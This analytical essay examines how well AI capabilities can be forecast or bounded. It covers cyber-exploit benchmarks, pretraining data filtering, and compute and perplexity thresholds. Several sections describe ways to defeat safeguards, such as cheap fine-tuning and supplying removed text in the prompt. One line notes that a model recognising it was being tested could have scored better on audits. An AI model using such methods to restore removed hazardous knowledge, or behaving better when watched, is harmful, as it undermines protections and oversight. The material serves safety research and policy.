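| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing 1,507 known flaws | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones: average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| The Last Ones: complete takeovers in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |
| ExploitGym: exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
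| Firefox 147: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

The first two rows show a solid improvement, and the others show a skill that barely existed before. One reason for the difference is that a complete attack fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete 0.6^10 of its attempts, or about 0.6%. If the next model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete about 60%. In real attempts, a model can notice a mistake and go back, but the effect is similar. A developer could predict the improvement in each step quite well and still be badly wrong about when complete attacks would start to work.

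Anthropic's measure of general progress also rose unexpectedly fast. The company combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single score, which has recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the recent period starts. The score for Mythos Preview is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to place the model precisely. Anthropic attributes the faster rise to specific advances by its human researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues instead that the model fits the old trend after allowing for its larger size and the time that had passed, though he regards the renewed ability to build larger models as a break in itself. On either account, people inside the company knew of a reason to expect a stronger model before they tested it. One model isn't enough to establish how well such knowledge predicts performance in general.

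### Was the jump smaller than reported?

Two months after the announcement, the research organisation Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The report separates finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that the announcement had treated together.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The interval for Mythos Preview is wide but excludes zero, so the model was very probably better than the trend predicted. Someone extending the line would have expected its level in about November 2026 instead of April. That error is serious for a company planning a release or a bank planning its defences,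 but small for someone asking only whether models would ever reach this level.

Some sceptics had reached a different conclusion because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was about equally good, or used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer benchmarks separate them better. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control for 21 of them, and no other model did so for any in the same set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked its results and transcripts. Scores on ExploitGym are further from the maximum. Its creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the required way, so 157 successes are roughly a quarter of the possible total.

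The evidence about finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, so the new model may not explain the whole rise. With the same money, older models might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples.

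The best test case may be curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. One program isn't enough to show whether the model improves on those tools, especially one that people had already searched so thoroughly. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. These improvements save defenders time, but they are a smaller achievement than the announcement suggested.

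The reported jump was real for exploits and possibly modest for finding flaws. The gap on CyberGym, the benchmark Anthropic used to illustrate the difference from Opus 4.6, is smaller than it was in April because Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's score from 67% to 74%. In July, AISI, which had no product to sell, described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed.

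I find no support in these results for the idea that the training was uninformative.

This case fits the modest reading. Anthropic had good reason to expect a model that was better at exploits, but it lacked a reliable estimate of how much better, and a decision about release depends on that estimate.

### What outsiders can check

Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model, and that the test conditions and humans' part in the tests were unclear. This was a fair complaint from the general public in April, but it applies less to AISI, which ran its own simulations without human help, or to the benchmark creators who read the transcripts. As Anthropic's partners fix the flaws, readers can also compare the published fingerprints with the documents they correspond to.

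Anthropic describes the training data only in general terms. It interviewed the researchers behind the recent advances to confirm that AI had contributed little to them, but it calls the details too sensitive to publish and has shared more only with external reviewers. Testing the finished model can't show how it was trained, because a model that learned to build exploits from general programming could get the same score on every test AISI has as one that learned from thousands of security exercises. GPT-5.5 got similar results within weeks, which suggests that the skill doesn't depend on something peculiar to Anthropic's methods. But OpenAI's training is also private, and it may have aimed at security more directly.

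Mythos Preview is therefore a counterexample to the strong reading only if we trust Anthropic's account of what it trained the model to do. The company had some reason to present the skill as a by-product, since deliberately building a hacking model would have looked worse. It also had reasons to be accurate, because its own staff and external reviewers know more than the public does. Whatever the training contained, the people who designed it relied on tests to find out what the model could do, and the first checkpoint they gave AISI could not complete a simulation that a later one completed.

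## Filtering training data to keep a capability out

Anthropic says that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and that the model became good at it anyway. Developers can also try to design training to keep a capability out of a model. The simplest method is data filtering, which means removing text on a subject before training starts. If the strong reading holds for any ability of a language model, it should hold here, because the developers deliberately left the model little to learn the subject from.

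### A model that had not read about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on text about biological threats. They work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and at AISI. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how much text about biological threats the researchers had removed from the training data.

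The filter starts with a list of 6,178 specialist terms. About 92% of web documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained largely on papers that experts had labelled, then checks the remaining documents and removes those it classifies as being about the subject. The classifier is meant to keep harmless biology documents in the training data. In one test, the word list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. Running both stages on all the text takes less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

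The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every web document the word list flagged, about 35 million of 410 million. A milder version used the classifier only for the final 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific text.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless, but experts chose them to indicate whether a model has more dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore showed three other models the options without the questions, and set aside the 405 questions that all three still answered correctly:

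| Training data | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Milder filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the 868 questions. In a second version of the test, the researchers showed the model no options and measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, which suggests that part of their remaining lead came from being good at multiple-choice tests. The filtered models' scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

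### How much fine-tuning the gap survived

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned their own models on 24,453 papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove, an attack that someone who had downloaded the weights could also carry out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after training.

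One family of those safeguards is unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it loses some of its knowledge. A well-known method called RMU trains the model to turn its internal representation of chosen topics into noise. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared RMU with filtering on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They then fine-tuned each version on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model:

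| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and the filtered models needed well over half that many to catch up. They had to learn most of the subject from scratch. The RMU model probably still had most of its knowledge, and fine-tuning only had to undo the scrambling.

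The same difference appears after harmless fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model for its own use. Circuit breaking, another method that scrambles a finished model's processing of chosen topics, quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change, because those models had no hidden knowledge for the training to bring back.

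But 10,000 steps is a small obstacle to a determined attacker. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) assume that this much training restores the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that creating the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000. Nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be. Filtering therefore makes the knowledge more expensive to restore, but doesn't establish that users can't restore it.

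### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

A user may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well. Filtering had removed facts, but the filtered models could still answer questions about a passage they were given.

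Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

This weakness matters less when the text is easy to find. Someone who can give a model the right paper already has it, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use a search tool directly. The model may still help by explaining a passage that its user cannot follow. As with the prompt that made Llama 4 a universal computer, we have to ask how much of the ability the user supplied. A claim that a filtered model lacks some knowledge is therefore about its weights. To use that claim as a capability bound, we would also have to specify what users can put in the prompt and whether the model can search the web.

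### When a filter does not do what its designers expect

Anthropic tried filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that the unfiltered model scored 33.7% on harmful questions and the filtered model scored 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. The filtered model was not significantly worse on general knowledge, prose or code. The unfiltered model knew little about these weapons, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well filtering would work for a more knowledgeable model. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning could reverse the effect.

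We learn more about what designers know from the researchers' choice of filter. They compared several classifiers on documents that language models had written for the test, and the most accurate was a large model given written instructions about what to flag. But when they used this model to double-check a smaller classifier's decisions, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful questions instead of lower, and the smaller classifier worked better alone. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

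O'Brien and colleagues were also surprised when teaching a filtered model false information about biological threats often raised its test score. They had expected the false information to make the model even harder to misuse. The score may have risen because the false documents still made the model familiar with the vocabulary. In both cases the designers knew exactly what they had put into the training data, but had to train and test a model to find out what effect it had.

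Companies publish few details of what they remove from training data, so a developer's statement that it filtered the data gives outsiders only weak evidence about what the model knows. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open model. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that found a form of filtering ineffective on that model, gpt-oss.

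### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters make mistakes because nobody can label hundreds of millions of documents perfectly. Shilov and colleagues tried to make such mistakes less harmful by controlling where in the network the knowledge goes. In each layer of a model with 254 million weights, they reserved a small group of weights for biology. Training then treated each Wikipedia article according to its label:

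| Article | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as another subject | The reserved weights are off, and the others change |
| Unlabelled | All the weights can change |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The model lost most of its biology knowledge, and restoring it took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as with the stricter filter. The method also made the model learn other subjects about 5% or 6% less efficiently.

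Reserving weights has an advantage over filtering when the labels miss some documents. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology article also changes mostly those weights, so the developer can still delete most of what the model learned from it. Shilov and colleagues measured this on a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, from which they tried to remove the Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same 144 million tokens, the model would have learned from all of them.

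*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could train one model and switch on the virology module only for customers with a legitimate need. With filtering, it would have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects.

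They also tested both methods with labels on only half the training data. They expressed each result as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance on the removed subjects, so 100% would mean that nothing had been removed. Filtering left 85% and the modules left 60%, so the modules did better but still left much of the capability in place.

### Larger models

Commercial models are far larger than those in these experiments, so it matters how the effects of filtering change with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and removed medical knowledge while trying to keep knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because an otherwise harmless page may contain a few sentences that teach the unwanted capability. They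 note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English web pages, which a filter for French documents would have missed.

The effect grew with model size. An ordinary model could match the largest filtered model at predicting medical text with only 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents instead gave a ratio of about 1/30. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, though their knowledge of biology also fell slightly.

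Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. They suggest that a small model improves on every subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its improvement on a subject comes from text about that subject, and it loses more when a developer removes that text. They have not tested whether the trend continues in the largest commercial models.

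Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, extended the test to models that predict protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. Larger models again lost more performance on viral proteins, and performance on other proteins barely changed. But fine-tuning on the removed data restored the performance of even the largest model for less than $80 of computing. Most of the relevant data is public, so scarcity can't protect this safeguard in the way O'Brien and colleagues hoped. The tests measured how well the models predict proteins, not their ability to cause harm.

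Larger models needed more training to restore performance in this study, which is encouraging, but the studies differ on whether they also needed more relative to their original training. That share fell with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments and rose in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, although Maiwald's models all trained on the same amount of data. We can't yet extrapolate either result to a model hundreds of times larger.

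### Inferring facts that no document states

Even a perfect filter removes only information stated explicitly in documents, and a model might work out a missing fact from hints spread over many harmless ones. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether models can do this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements of the distance between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". The statements had to be combined to identify the place as Paris, because all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away and the distances were slightly inaccurate.

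The model then had to name the hidden city without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning. Across five such cities, it was right 56% of the time. It could also often answer questions about the city's country or local food. Training had rewarded only accurate distances, but a model that has already learned where Paris is can predict all of them by treating City 50337 as Paris.

The models' reliability varied greatly across the other four tasks, which used coins, arithmetic and logic. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could indicate which way a coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers could often state the rule connecting them, such as "add 14", but they struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. When the training data mixed two rules without naming them, GPT-3.5 usually failed to identify the pair, although it did better than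 chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because real cases would need much more complicated reasoning. Their training data also contained only relevant hints, thousands for each city, whereas in ordinary web text the hints would be rare. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a different test of inference from training data, in which GPT-4o succeeded on some behaviours and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability. All these models are now old, and the stronger ones did better, which is a reason to expect current models to do better still.

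O'Brien and colleagues' results are some evidence that models don't infer the filtered facts from the remaining text. Their filtered models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, including plenty of ordinary science, and still scored at chance when the test gave no answer options. If they inferred any of the missing facts, it didn't raise their scores above chance. But a model with 6.9 billion weights that scores about 53% on the full test is a poor guide to what a much stronger model could infer from the same text.

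### Missing knowledge and missing skill

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why their filter succeeded while attempts to filter out toxic language have had mixed results. A model can't guess an arbitrary experimental result, but it can produce toxic language without having read any particular document. Some models trained on less toxic text were easier to manipulate, possibly because they had learned less about what to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

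A skill is harder to remove than a fact because a model can learn it from many kinds of text and practice. If a developer removes every document about computer security, the model may not know the names of famous attacks or how they worked. But ordinary programming still teaches much of what an attacker needs, and a filter on web text would not affect later training that rewards working code. Roland and colleagues call such abilities entangled, and accept that there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

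The experiment with the cybersecurity module does not settle whether filtering could prevent hacking. It removed academic papers on the subject and measured how well the model predicted similar papers, but a model's ability to predict papers need not match its ability to find flaws in code. Testing the skill itself would require filtering the training data of a model that could otherwise build exploits, then checking whether it still can.

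Filtering removes documents from the training data, but it doesn't rule out any setting of the weights. It only makes some settings less likely to result from training. The ban on feedback in evolved circuits gave a firmer guarantee because it excluded every circuit that could break the rule. Filtering can still keep obscure facts out of a model until someone supplies them. To keep out a skill like Mythos Preview's, the developer would probably have to remove most of the programming material as well, and few customers would want the resulting model.

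## Training compute and prediction error as measures of capability

Outsiders can do little with a developer's statement that it filtered the training data, but the amount of computing used in training and how well the resulting model predicts text can each be given as a single number. Laws in Europe and the United States already use the amount of computing to decide which models need extra scrutiny. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on how well models predict text.

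### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of basic arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that go into making a model. For a transformer, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

Training a network takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and about four more calculate how a small change in the weight would alter the loss. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data had 6.9 billion weights and read 550 billion tokens, so training each one took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

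Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) also list a method for estimating training compute from hardware use. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that, the total is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

Three legal thresholds use this count:

| Rule | Operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | A model that generates language counts as general-purpose |
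| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The model presumably poses "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The model counts as a frontier model, and the law covers its developer |

Llama 3.1's training compute is between the second and third thresholds. The lowest threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

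The European threshold creates only a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It describes the threshold as an initial one and says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. The legislators therefore treated compute as a rough guide to capability, at least in the Act's text.

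These rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. California's SB 53 is also in force. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes what California still has to decide in implementing it, including which companies it should cover, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

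### Perplexity and the scaling law

During training, the loss for a token is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. The average loss over a text is called log-perplexity, and perplexity is 2 raised to that average. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

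Developers can forecast this number before they train a large model. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The loss here uses natural logarithms instead of base 2. The 1.69 estimates how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect model, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both the weights and the tokens by ten takes a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Other researchers later disputed the exact constants, but formulas of this shape work well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had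 predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

The formula holds only for a particular architecture, dataset and training method, and it predicts the average loss over all kinds of text. A model can gain an important ability with little change in that average. Suppose 100 tokens in every million are the answers to multiplication problems, and a model improves from giving each a probability of about 1/1,000 to giving each a probability near 1. Its loss on each of those tokens falls by about 10 bits, but the average loss falls by only 0.001 bits per token, too little for someone watching the loss curve to notice.

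### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. On short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved steeply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23, so compute alone did not determine when the ability appeared.

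Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from the way researchers keep score. Many of these tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. As with a ten-step exploit, a model that gets each of ten tokens right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

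| Each token right | All ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a task requires every token of a 20-token answer to be right, a model whose chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.8 will still fail almost every time, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 takes it from usually wrong to usually right. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size when nearly correct sums earned partial credit. It also reports that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

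All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. Developers can use partial credit to anticipate a jump. If they see accuracy per token rise from 0.7 to 0.8, they can calculate that whole answers will soon start to come out right. But this works only if they chose to measure that task, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't.

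In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on the same data. Models with the same loss, or prediction error, did about equally well on the tests regardless of size, which is good evidence that loss is a better guide to capability than size. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used continuous scores. They found these values by testing models on both sides of them, so a developer could not have identified them from the loss curve in advance.

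Multiple-choice tests pose a further difficulty because the score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one (Schaeffer et al., 2024). Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.20 but raises that of one wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.25. The model now picks the wrong answer, even though it has become better at predicting the right one. To forecast the score, researchers would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes, which a scaling law for loss doesn't cover.

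### Forecasting scores on realistic tasks

Developers and governments mostly want to know how models will do on long tasks that involve tools. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting this. Some predict a test score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and then convert it into a test score. The paper tests each method by fitting it only to earlier models and then predicting the scores of later ones.

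They based their forecast of future models on release date and the preference rating, not on compute. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, solved about 81%. This is a respectable forecast for a year ahead. However, it relied on the trend in finished models' results, so it gave no information about tasks without such results.

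### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. He sees most of what AI systems do as harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than ordinary tests, and can be measured before reinforcement learning starts.

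He also published measurements that companies normally keep secret. They cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's codebase that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it.

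Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, the company would reach that level in roughly two and a half to four months.

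Pachocki adds that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them today. He has the full curve and helped design the training behind it, and he uses the curve to predict that something important will change. The measure may be quite good for that purpose, but it can't support a claim that a model at 0.72 is unable to do a particular dangerous thing.

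Models from different companies are harder to compare than models from the same company, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16, a loss of 4 bits. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity is 4, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive limit based on perplexity would be stricter for Anthropic. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem, but the companies would also have to agree on a test text.

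### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after it is trained to predict text. His first objection to using loss as a limit is that it leaves out everything the model later learns from reinforcement learning.

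The figures make this objection hard to dismiss. They appear in a Chinese account of the exchange, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

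A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own data, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. By contrast, OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than before, but the rise in its models' capability scores has not sped up nearly as much.

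Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily raise a model's perplexity without making the final model less capable. They could change how training ends, or use an objective other than predicting the next token, and then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. A company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of 0. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

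He also worries that a cap would push companies towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models with similar later training, the larger the model, the better it behaved, though Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The largest was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

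These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki's wording includes "other measurements", and he had listed progress outside text prediction as a problem. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple cap because it would slow development, but they think later training alone may be enough to turn an existing model into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a company could keep its promise about perplexity and still produce the kind of system the promise was meant to delay. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model.

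### How a fixed compute threshold wears out

Kaplan's post also weakens the case for training compute as a measure of capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post notes that "most" may not include the largest models, such as Mythos Preview, which may have used more. Even so, SB 53's definition of a frontier model apparently excludes much of Anthropic's range.

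The company had foreseen rapid growth. In 2025, it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and that future ones would be much bigger, according to a passage by Mollick that Willison (2025) quotes. Better methods then did much of the work that people had expected more computing to do. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that developers need about six times less computing each year to reach the same capability. If so, the computing needed after t years is

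original compute / 6^t.

For a capability that takes 10^26 operations at the start, this gives:

| Years later | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of ten about every 15 months. By December 2026, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^23 operations to match the performance that took 10^25 in July 2024, when the EU published the AI Act. The smaller figure is barely above the level at which the Commission classifies a model as general-purpose.

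The sixfold rate is uncertain, and it may not apply equally to every ability. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a rate ten times as high. At that rate, the computing needed to reach the ability a threshold was set for would fall tenfold in under seven months. One commenter objects that this figure depends on comparisons with models whose developers had used computing very inefficiently. Even with a threefold yearly gain, the tenfold fall would take only about two years.

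Besides efficiency, changes in how models are trained and used make training compute a less reliable measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when legislators drafted the AI Act, text prediction took 90% to 99% of all training compute, and more of it reliably produced a better model. Developers now also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The small model can gain much of the larger one's skill with a far lower training compute count, unless regulators include the compute that produced those outputs. Training compute also excludes the compute used to run the model after training, for example on long reasoning or repeated attempts.

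### The case for a cheap first filter

Training compute has practical advantages over tests of a finished model. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, so a regulator can ask for precautions in advance. The figure doesn't depend on a tester's skill at writing prompts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips a company owns and how long they ran. A compute threshold also spares universities and small firms the cost of safety assessments for models that are very unlikely to need them.

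A legal threshold should work like the word list in O'Brien and colleagues' data filter, which missed very little and left the finer decisions to a classifier. Flagging too many models creates some paperwork, but a model that the threshold misses may never get a closer look. A threshold of 10^25 is therefore a better first filter than one of 10^26, particularly since the Commission can still add models that fall below it.

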